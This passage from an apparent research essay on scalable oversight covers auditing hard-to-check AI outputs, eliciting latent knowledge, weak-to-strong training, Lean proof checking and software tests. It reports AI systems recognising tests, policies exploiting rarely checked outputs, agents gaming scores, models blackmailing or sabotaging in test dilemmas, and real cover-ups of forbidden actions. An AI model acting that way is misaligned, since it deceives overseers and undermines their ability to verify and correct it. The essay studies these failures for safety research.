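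Manski considers assumptions like an equal error rate in both parts rarely credible unless chance decided which data are missing, though they are tempting because they give a single number. Chance didn't decide which answers about the novel people can check. The uncheckable ones depend on the whole book, which probably also makes them harder to get right. They may also go wrong in different ways. An answer about one chapter might misquote a sentence, while an answer about the whole book might quote everything correctly but misunderstand the narrator. If labellers mark only the checkable answers, training also does nothing directly to discourage mistakes in the rest.

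Dividing the work at random can narrow the range without assuming that hard and easy questions have the same error rate. Suppose the company splits the answers at random between two teams, so that the policy's true error rate is about the same in each half. The first team can check 80% of its answers and finds that 1% of these are wrong, which gives the range above. The second team includes a literary scholar and can check a different 70%, of which 6% are wrong, so its range is 4.2% to 34.2%. The true rate must lie in both ranges, which puts it between 4.2% and 20.8%. The first team checked its answers accurately, but most of the errors in its half were in answers it couldn't check.

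### Outputs that are only expensive to check

Many outputs that seem uncheckable can be checked, but checking them all routinely would take too much time or money. An expert could read the whole novel and the criticism of it, a laboratory could repeat an experiment, and an engineer could wait to see whether a repair lasts. Checking even a small random sample can reveal a lot about the error rate. If experts spend two weeks on each of 30 randomly chosen answers from the unchecked 20% and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate there is below 9.5%. Those 60 weeks of work would lower the upper limit on the overall error rate from 20.8% to 2.7%. If six of the 30 are wrong, the overall rate is probably nearer 5% than 1%, and the developer has found a serious problem.

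The sample has to stay random, so if the experts can't settle three of the 30 answers, the company has to count those as possible mistakes rather than replace them with easier ones.

Where experts are looking for good solutions and not measuring an error rate, AI can save much of their time by discarding bad ones first. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, express the cost as the number of solutions an expert has to read for each valid one found:

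1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR)).

Here p is the share of solutions that are valid, TNR is the share of invalid solutions that the AI filter discards, and FNR is the share of valid ones that it discards by mistake. If 1% of solutions are valid, an expert without a filter reads 100 for each valid one. On university competition problems, with FNR held to about 5%, a filter based on repeated votes by one model discarded 38% of invalid solutions, which would reduce the expert's reading to 65 solutions for each valid one. The researchers' best filter discarded 90%, which would reduce it to 12. A filter can't replace the audit because it fails to recognise the invalid solutions that it lets through.

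Experts still have work to do after filtering. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI screened 700 conjectures listed as open among the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems before experts evaluated the results. The experts classed 13 as addressed, but the solutions to eight of those were already in the literature.

Some failures, such as a drug's long-term side effects, appear too late for an audit to use. An audit can instead use questions that people have already answered but that are absent from the policy's training data. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, suggest testing AI systems that do research on projects that finished after the system's training data ends. This gives a quick check on realistic research, although it favours problems that people were able to solve.

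Other outputs can't be checked in any acceptable way. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of predicting whether an advanced AI system would misbehave if given the chance to do serious harm. Nobody can safely give it that chance to find out. If 5% of outputs are like this and experts can check the other 15% by sampling, 30 checks that find no errors reduce the upper limit only to 7.2%, because all of the 5% could still be wrong.

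### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions need knowledge from several fields, so no single expert can answer them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each specialist a much easier question. Suppose an AI system chooses among four diagnoses, each from a different branch of medicine. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with the patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease.

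For each case, the developer picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the diagnosis belongs to their field. If the specialist says yes, the developer has the answer. If the specialist says no, that rules out one option. A system that is right never chooses the ruled-out option, and a system that is wrong chooses it one time in three on average. If q is the share of these cases in which the system avoids the ruled-out option and K is the number of options, then

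accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time is right 70% of the time. So the developer can measure accuracy on cases that no single doctor could have judged, without assuming that those cases resemble easier ones.

The method needs more labels because each one carries less information. To match the precision of ordinary labels, it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. This is about four times as many in the medical example, but 71 times with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

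In tests on exam questions, the estimates were right on average but often imprecise. On one medical exam, 300 such labels gave an accuracy of 92.7%, the same as the full answer key. On a broader set of questions they gave 77%, close to the true 78%, but the standard deviation across runs was 12 points. On a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, the method estimated 11% where ordinary labels gave 19%. Combining both kinds of label usually worked better than using either alone. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI workflows, and the results beat hand-designed workflows on three tasks. They reported the better of two versions of the signal, which may slightly overstate this result.

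Yin and colleagues generated the labels from known answers, without specialists, so they couldn't measure how often a real cardiologist would wrongly rule out heart disease. Such mistakes matter because the formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1, or 15 when there are 16 options. The method also needs a list that contains the right answer, with each option in someone's field. This could work for a software fault, where each component's engineers can rule out their own component, but it is hard to see how it would work for a research plan.

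### When evaluators overrate what they can check

All these calculations assume that people can judge the outputs they call checkable. Suppose the company's readers can't actually judge one in twenty of the answers they call checkable. Those answers make up 4% of the total, so the range of possible error rates becomes four percentage points wider, and the audit's results would not show this.

Proofs are a good test because mathematicians normally regard them as checkable. Nie and colleagues used their system to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found that each contained mistakes OpenAI's internal review had missed. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions survived. All 11 would therefore have passed an audit of their main results and failed an audit for significant mistakes in the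 proofs, so the company has to decide which standard to use before it starts.

Repeating a weak check doesn't make it reliable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also describes an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture in which the reviewing system caught a major error. A model repaired the proof and three more AI reviews found nothing, but the original reviewing system found another error that invalidated it. As with Zhou's panels of AI judges, reviewers that share a blind spot can all approve the same mistake.

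The best response is to have a slower, more expert team recheck a random sample of the answers that the first readers approved. If the team finds mistakes, the company can correct its estimate of s, the share of mistakes that the first readers notice. The corrected estimate still omits mistakes that both teams miss.

### When the policy can tell what people will check

A policy might also be careful only where checking is likely. If labellers open only the first 20 chapters, training rewards accurate quotations from those chapters and any convincing quotation from the rest, accurate or not.

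Current models can often recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, and it identified at least 98.9% of those from each kind of standard evaluation as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told they were dealing with real users still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because its outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested. A clean result is much less reassuring when a model recognises the test, although recognition doesn't prove that the model behaves differently.

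Developers can respond by auditing real work. After the policy has finished all its answers, the developer uses random numbers that the policy can't predict to choose which ones people will check. The policy can't treat the chosen answers differently, so their error rate differs from that of the rest of the group only by chance. When a developer has to test a model before release, reusing real conversations also helps. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, signs that the model recognised a test were up to 2.6 times as common in simulated conversations as in real ones.

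Random selection hides which of the checkable answers people will check, but a capable policy could learn that nobody ever checks answers about the whole novel. Giving every answer some chance of a two-week examination helps here too, because the policy then can't safely treat any group of questions as unsupervised. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that models may still recognize some tasks as tests, because the tasks involve high stakes that models don't yet face in ordinary use.

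If checks are rare, the penalty for failing one has to be large. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, by Saunders, explores how to discourage hidden faults that an overseer will seldom detect. Suppose the company checks one answer in 100 and its experts notice half of the hidden faults in the answers they check. They will catch one hidden fault in 200, so the penalty has to be more than 199 times what the policy gains from a fault that goes unnoticed. The policy would receive this penalty so rarely that it might learn to produce the fault long before training corrected it. The proposal also assumes that the policy understands how the penalties work and that the overseer has some way to detect each fault.

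That last assumption fails for outputs that nobody can check, however much effort they spend. The chance of detection is then zero, and no penalty is large enough to make up for that. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike calls relying on a model's behaviour in such cases a "leap of faith", and expects superhuman models to know when developers are taking it.

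## Whether training on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones

Leike's leap of faith could still work. Someone who learns to add two-digit numbers can usually add ten-digit ones, because the rule doesn't depend on length. A reward model that learns from correct labels on easy questions might apply the same standard to hard ones. The company with the novel would collect labels only for questions that a reader can settle from one chapter, and discard any label the readers doubted. In those examples, good answers are the ones the text supports, so the reward model might also favour answers the text supports when it scores answers about the whole book. R_train would then keep tracking R* past the judgement limit without anyone having to judge the hard answers.

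The difficulty is that correct labels on easy questions fit more than one rule.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and searches for a sequence whose predicted video people would like. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

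Developers could add a second output, called a reporter, and train it to answer such questions in cases simple enough for people to be sure what happened. Two kinds of reporter would get all of these cases right. A direct translator puts the system's own representation of the situation into human terms, while a human simulator predicts and reports what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe. Their answers would differ only in cases where that person would be wrong about what happened.

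The same thing can happen with the novel. Suppose a reward model with access to the whole book could learn to approve either answers that the book supports or answers that a reader given fifteen minutes would believe. The company has 1,000 easy answers and 200 hard ones, and readers given that much time judge 120 of the hard ones correctly.

| What the company compares the reward model with | Matches if it learned "the book supports this" | Matches if it learned "a hurried reader would believe this" |
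|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy answers, all labelled correctly | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 easy answers, 20 labelled wrongly by hurried readers | 980 | 1,000 |
| The same answers after an expert corrects the 20 labels | 1,000 | 980 |
| 200 hard answers, labelled by hurried readers | 120 | 200 |
| 200 hard answers, true quality | 200 | 120 |

If the labels on easy answers are perfect, the two rules have the same training error, so there is no reason to prefer either. If the readers make even a few predictable mistakes, the bad rule has the lower training error because it reproduces them. Testing on hard answers with ordinary labels makes this worse, because the company would see the bad rule agree with 100% of the labels and the good rule with 60%.

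### What better labels can rule out

Correcting just 20 labels reverses the preference, so developers should look for cases where ordinary evaluators would be fooled but someone knows the truth. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer and loses reward.

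But a reporter that simulates a tireless observer who checks all 100 flaws gives the right answer. It would still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, perhaps through debate. Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that even if this works perfectly, training a network directly on data may discover some things with much less compute than any process people can follow. For example, a model might learn to predict how proteins fold, while training one that could also explain why would take far more compute. Developers with only about enough compute to train the first model would then have a system that relies on facts nobody could explain to the labellers.

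Their most speculative proposal is to search for the new understanding of the world that would let people make the best predictions, and have people adopt it. That understanding might have no concept that corresponds to "diamond", in which case people couldn't use it to say whether the diamond was there.

Better labels are still worth paying for. An expert's corrections rule out a reporter that gives the answers a hurried reader would believe, and that may be enough for all the questions the company cares about. But a reporter that simulates the best-informed person available would match every label that person could supply, so even the best available labels would not rule it out.

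### Which rule training finds

When the labels fit more than one rule, the outcome depends on which rule is easier for training to find. Christiano, Cotra and Xu think it plausible at first sight that the honest rule would be easier. The system already needs an accurate picture of the situation to make its predictions, and translating that picture may be the most natural way to answer questions, while simulating a person's mistakes seems to take extra work.

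Predicting a person's reaction to a video could also be easier than translating the system's concepts, if those concepts are very different from ours. Rewarding simple or fast reporters would then favour the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are more variable instead. A dishonest reporter could get that reward without becoming more honest, by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that a person would consider consistent with the video.

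Christiano, Cotra and Xu reject a training method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, so a method they reject might still work in most cases. Their counterexamples give good reason to doubt that honest answers on easy questions guarantee honest answers on hard ones, but they don't show how often training would produce a human simulator. In 2021 the three researchers hoped for significant progress within a year. In 2026, Yueh-Han and colleagues still listed eliciting a model's knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

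There is experimental evidence that the same labels can lead to different rules. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about how they were meant to behave, then trained them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could learn different values, depending on which documents they were given. Developers can therefore influence which rule a model learns, but they still need a way to find out which one it learned.

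### Reward models on unfamiliar tasks

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested how well reward models apply what they learn on one task to another. They built 69 pairs of datasets, trained a reward model on one dataset in each pair and tested it on the other. The reward model had to pick which of two responses followed an instruction better, so guessing would score 50%.

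Many of the results support the optimistic view that training carries over. After training only on Python programming problems, a 30-billion-parameter reward model based on LLaMA scored 84% on questions about American history. After training on easy visual puzzles, it scored about 75% on much harder ones.

Clymer and colleagues then wrote test questions where the response that followed the instruction was not the one that sounded most like ordinary human text. Some included an offer of $100 to disobey, and the reward model often scored the disobedient response higher. It also gave higher scores to answers that repeated common misconceptions. On average across these trick questions, ordinary training improved on the untrained model by 9% of what the model was capable of. Random guessing would have improved on it by 8%, because the untrained model did worse than chance. Larger models did better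 on the unfamiliar subjects but not, on average, on the trick questions.

The reward model had therefore learned something that usually goes along with following instructions. Over all 69 tests, it picked the right response 66% of the time, but 70% of the time it picked the response to which the untrained model assigned a higher probability as text. Clymer and colleagues suspect that reward models more easily learn features that are common in the original training text, but they found only weak evidence for this. The mistakes show that a model can do well on a distant subject without learning the standard its developers intended. They aren't quite the mistakes a human simulator would make, since few people would advise taking the $100.

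Methods that work with a model's internal activity did somewhat better. The best one looks for a direction in that activity that separates good responses from bad. On the 15 hardest pairs, it gained 12% over the untrained model, out of a possible 48%, while ordinary training gained 4%. It was still close to chance or worse on six of the 15.

A score of 84% on history questions is impressive for a model trained only on Python, but it still means about one wrong choice in six. Clymer and colleagues point out that a reward model has to be right in the worst case, not just on average, because a policy may learn to exploit its mistakes.

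### A weak model as the teacher

Nobody can yet test what happens when people train a system far more capable than themselves, so researchers let a small model play the part of the people. The small model labels the data, a larger one learns from those labels, and researchers check the larger model against correct answers that they kept out of its training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced this approach. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

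PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Here "weak" is the small model's accuracy, "result" is the large model's accuracy after learning from the small one, and "ceiling" is the large model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the large model is only as accurate as the small one.

A student can do better than its teacher when the teacher's mistakes are random, but it can learn mistakes that follow a pattern, as any reward model can. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that the student's error depends on the teacher's accuracy and on how well the teacher's confidence matches that accuracy, and that too much training makes the student overfit to the teacher's labels. A student that reproduced every label, including the wrong ones, would be a simulator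 of its teacher.

Recent results look far better than the early ones. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) used a teacher with half a billion parameters to train a student with 4 billion to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, these PGRs would mean student accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

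The methods didn't always work on other tasks and models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plainer account of the same study, reports that the agents' best method reached 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect a simple scoring method caused the weak result, and they tested only one idea at this scale.

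### Using consistency in place of labels

Several of the agents' methods relied less on the teacher's labels than on what the student had already learned. This approach, called unsupervised elicitation, suits cases where human labels are poor because it tries to do without them. One well-known technique, Contrast-Consistent Search, looks in a model's internal activity for a signal that behaves as truth should, so that if a statement gets a probability of 80%, its negation should get 20%.

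The agents combined this technique with a check that the student's judgments stay consistent when the order of the responses changes, and reached a PGR of 0.93. If the student gives response A a 90% chance of being better than B, it should give B a 10% chance of being better than A when the two are swapped. If it gives B 60% instead, the two answers contradict each other, and training discourages this without using correct answers.

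However, false beliefs can be consistent. A reader who has misunderstood the narrator may give compatible answers to every question about the farm, and so would a reward model that had learned to predict this reader. The signal also doesn't show which end means "true". The agents' method chose the direction that agreed with the weak teacher on most examples. This works as long as the teacher is right more often than wrong, but the method would choose the wrong direction on questions where people are usually mistaken.

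The student's untrained predictions must also be strong enough to use. The method that failed on code relied heavily on them, and they were much weaker on code than in mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4's untrained preferences between real chat responses were also too weak to correct many labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked it only for a single-letter choice, so letting it reason first might reveal stronger preferences.

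### Two reports from Anthropic

Developers of commercial models face a similar problem when they train good behaviour in some situations and hope it carries over to others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different data.

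| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these reasoned examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

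In the advice conversations, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk about it. They still worked as well as about 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%.

Training on dilemmas like the tests improved the test results but not the scores on separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. For a developer who relied on the blackmail test, this training would have removed a sign of the underlying problem without fixing it.

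Seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models. It increasingly has to investigate real misbehaviour by models, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

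The two reports conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training barely carried over, and they reached the better results by trying many datasets. They warn that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. Together, the reports suggest that good behaviour can carry over to situations quite unlike the training, but that developers can't assume it has until they test it in such situations.

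*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes attempts at Google DeepMind to remove unwanted traits from models by deleting the training examples that displayed them. This often worked surprisingly poorly. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses got rid of blackmail in a contrived test, but deleting the prompts altogether did not. Engels and Nanda don't yet know which features of the remaining data pass the behaviour on. So even if people could verify every label in a training set, they might not be able to predict what a model would learn from it.

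All this evidence concerns behaviour that people can recognise. They can easily identify blackmail in a transcript, however little the transcript resembles the training data. Yueh-Han and colleagues similarly found that their agents' fixes for deception and other failures carried over to a benchmark held out from training and to models up to 4.7 times larger, but each of those failures already had a public test. We can learn a lot from these studies about how well training carries over to unfamiliar situations, but much less about situations where people would give the wrong verdict.

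### Why hidden answers are only a substitute

Clymer and colleagues compare their tests to wind tunnels, which engineers use to test aircraft before anyone flies them. A reward model that fails to apply a standard learned on easy mathematics to university problems probably won't apply it to research beyond human ability. Success is harder to interpret because someone knows the right answers in every such test, which makes the problem different from judging research beyond human ability.

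Correct answers help researchers choose a method. The nine agents in the weak-to-strong study never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked, and they used the PGR they received each time to decide which ideas to pursue. A developer with no correct answers couldn't calculate a PGR, and so couldn't tell the method that reached 0.47 on code from the one that did harm.

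The answers also helped Wen, Qiu and colleagues catch cheating. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and had the student choose it without consulting the teacher. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge. The researchers disqualified these entries. Limiting the number of submissions prevented such tricks only if the limit was extremely strict.

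A small model may also be a misleading substitute for a human teacher. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which contains people's misconceptions as well as their knowledge. A student could therefore learn to say what a person would believe much more easily than what a particular small model would say. If so, students would copy human mistakes more readily than a small model's, and the experiments would make human supervision look safer than it is.

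The most basic difference is that people can usually work out the hidden answers. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgement, so methods that succeed there may fail on superhuman work. Even a PGR of 1 might only mean the student had learned what a good expert would believe. In the vault example, that student would report any tampering an expert could detect but miss tampering that no expert understands.

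Clymer and colleagues suggest using tasks at which models already beat people, such as predicting the next word of a text, where the right answer is known from the text. Researchers could train a reward model on human verdicts about passages that people find easy, then test it on passages where people usually guess wrong. A reward model that had learned only to imitate human judgement would fail, so passing would be much better evidence of the generalisation developers hope for.

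## Outputs that a program can check

Many tasks, from predicting the next word of a text to much harder problems in mathematics, have answers that can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. A computer can check a proof that no person could have found, so the validated region can extend past the point where people can judge the work. How far it extends depends on what the program checks and what it leaves to people.

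### A small program that checks every step

A proof assistant is software that checks proofs written in a formal language as exact as computer code. Lean, which dates from 2013, is the most popular among mathematicians. Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

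Lean does this checking with a small program called the kernel, which applies a fixed set of rules. One rule allows a proof to conclude B if it has established A and that A implies B. The kernel checks that every step applies such a rule to axioms (statements accepted without proof), definitions or earlier results. If a single step fits no rule, the kernel rejects the whole proof.

The kernel checks only the formal steps, so an eloquent explanation makes no difference and nobody has to trust the proof's author, whether that is a professor or a policy trained to win approval. Such checking matters even among honest mathematicians. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

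The kernel itself can have soundness bugs, which let it accept a proof of something false, and Lean has had at least one. A policy rewarded when the kernel accepts its proofs would gain from finding another. The main protection is that people can export a proof and check it with independent programs, as Lean's creator, de Moura, notes in *Lean* (2026). A false proof would then have to exploit a bug in every checker.

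Until recently, formal proofs took far too much work for everyday use. Hales estimates about 20 years of human labour for a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible. In 2026, AI systems became able to turn an ordinary proof into a formal one. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

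### Proving the wrong statement

A proof assistant's kernel checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what its author intended.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a formal version that looks right but leaves out "positive". Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. People would discover the mistake when every attempt to prove this version failed.

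A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. The correct statement, which Asher quotes in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026), requires 0 < a, 0 < b and 0 < c. If someone typed a < 0 instead of 0 < a, the theorem would be about numbers that don't exist, because no natural number is less than 0. Any claim about such numbers is true, so Lean would accept a one-line proof.

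| Condition in the formal statement | Is the statement true? | What happens in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| None | No, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ | Every attempted proof fails |
| 0 < a, 0 < b, 0 < c | Yes, and it is Fermat's Last Theorem | The kernel accepts a very long proof |
| a < 0, 0 < b, 0 < c | Yes, but only because no such a exists | The kernel accepts a one-line proof |

The mistake can also be in a definition, where someone who reads only the theorem won't see it. Lean's website includes a short proof that every number greater than 1 has a prime factor. It defines a prime as a number n greater than 1 that no number between 1 and n divides. If the definition left out "greater than 1", 1 would be prime, because there are no numbers between 1 and 1. The theorem would then be trivial, since 1 divides everything, but its wording would be the same.

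Definitions in research mathematics can be very long. Buzzard points out that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library, which human experts have checked. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, and the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

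Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against some mistakes. If the list left out a group, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But if one definition on the list were loose enough to include groups that don't belong, the theorem could still be proved, and more easily.

Even so, people can read 5,600 lines, which is only about 2% of the more than 250,000 that the file containing the statement draws on. They also need to stop the policy from choosing an easier target. If a developer rewards a policy for every theorem it proves and also lets it write the statements, training will favour statements with mistakes that make them easier to prove. People should settle the statement and definitions before the policy starts work.

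Wrong definitions can spread because later theorems build on earlier ones. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalisation but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think a poor job is more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

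About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and Buzzard notes that the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that relied on a sign error. But the withdrawals are only weak evidence for formal checking, because a single error caused all three, and an error in a random manuscript would have about a 55% chance of being in one without code. The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust the checked results.

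Lean code also has to prove the theorem that the paper claims. By Buzzard's count, 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with code, and in around 38 of those the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. A reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the kernel had checked the whole result.

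Where the formal statement does match the paper, people can accept results that they couldn't find themselves. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, each with a formal proof. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* that all ten together cost about $2,000 in computing. In September the company proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Hales notes that this proof also came with a Lean version. In each case the policy solved a problem that mathematicians hadn't managed to solve, and the kernel could still check the proof.

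### A proof too long to read

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem tests whether people can accept an argument they can't follow. Andrew Wiles's first proof, from 1993, contained an error, which he repaired with help from his former student Richard Taylor. Bailey (2026) writes in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* that the final version, from 1995, was 129 pages and took months of painstaking work to verify.

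In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote it in 11 days, working largely autonomously, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. The proof has more than 13 million lines. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take a person about 465 days.

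Buzzard checked the proof by computer. The code was too big for Buzzard's own machine, so Anthropic provided access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that the code compiled and passed a check by a separate tool. The result shows that an AI system can write an argument far too long for anyone to read and that people can still verify the conclusion. Buzzard writes that the result tells mathematicians essentially nothing new about the theorem, which Buzzard was already 99.9% sure was true.

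They can do this because the final statement is only a few lines long. Asher used AI agents to compare parts of the proof with the papers it was based on, and found that some intermediate results differed. For example, the Lean code defines "modular" curves by a different property than the papers do, and Asher didn't find a formal proof connecting the two. This doesn't weaken Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. It would matter to a mathematician who wanted to reuse the result about modular curves and assumed that "modular" had its usual meaning.

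Anthropic later had 1,000 agents prove the theorem again with much less guidance. They finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long as the first (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). The researchers gave them 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements used and 47 results that the earlier agents had already proved. A grader then checked each submitted proof. This setup gave the agents no opportunity to make the theorem easier by rewriting it.

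### Software tests cover only some cases

Developers could in principle prove that a program meets a formal specification for every possible input, but they usually rely on tests. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. In one task, METR asked an AI agent to write a function that cuts out part of a text and counts an emoji as a single character. The human author had written 26 tests for it, but the function could be given an unlimited number of different texts, so it could pass every test and still fail on another text.

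METR has twice checked whether code that passes tests is good enough to use. In one study, *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed all the human author's tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to use.

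All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other faults such as code that was hard to maintain. One didn't perform its main function correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the tasks had taken human developers. METR excluded several other runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

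The second comparison was larger, and its reviewers were maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the software. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes that five AI models had written for 95 reported problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them.

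METR divided each model's approval rate by that 68%, so a model scored 50% if maintainers approved 34% of its changes. On this scale, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers (34.9 points without the adjustment). Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Maintainers rejected some of the passing code because it failed to fix the problem or broke something else, and some because of its style or quality, so these figures don't mean that half of it was wrong. Their verdicts are also human labels, not R*, and they rejected almost a third of the code that their own projects had once accepted. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different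 for current systems.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests written for one particular change may reject other valid solutions. This seems to have been uncommon in METR's sample, where only one of 27 problems had a change that failed the tests but that maintainers would have accepted.

A developer who uses tests only to measure a policy can allow for such gaps. Training a policy on the tests is riskier because it reinforces any output that passes. Moya and colleagues' policy, for example, learned to get only the last two digits right. Adding tests helps catch wrong results, but documentation and readability are much harder to test automatically.

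### Proteins in a laboratory

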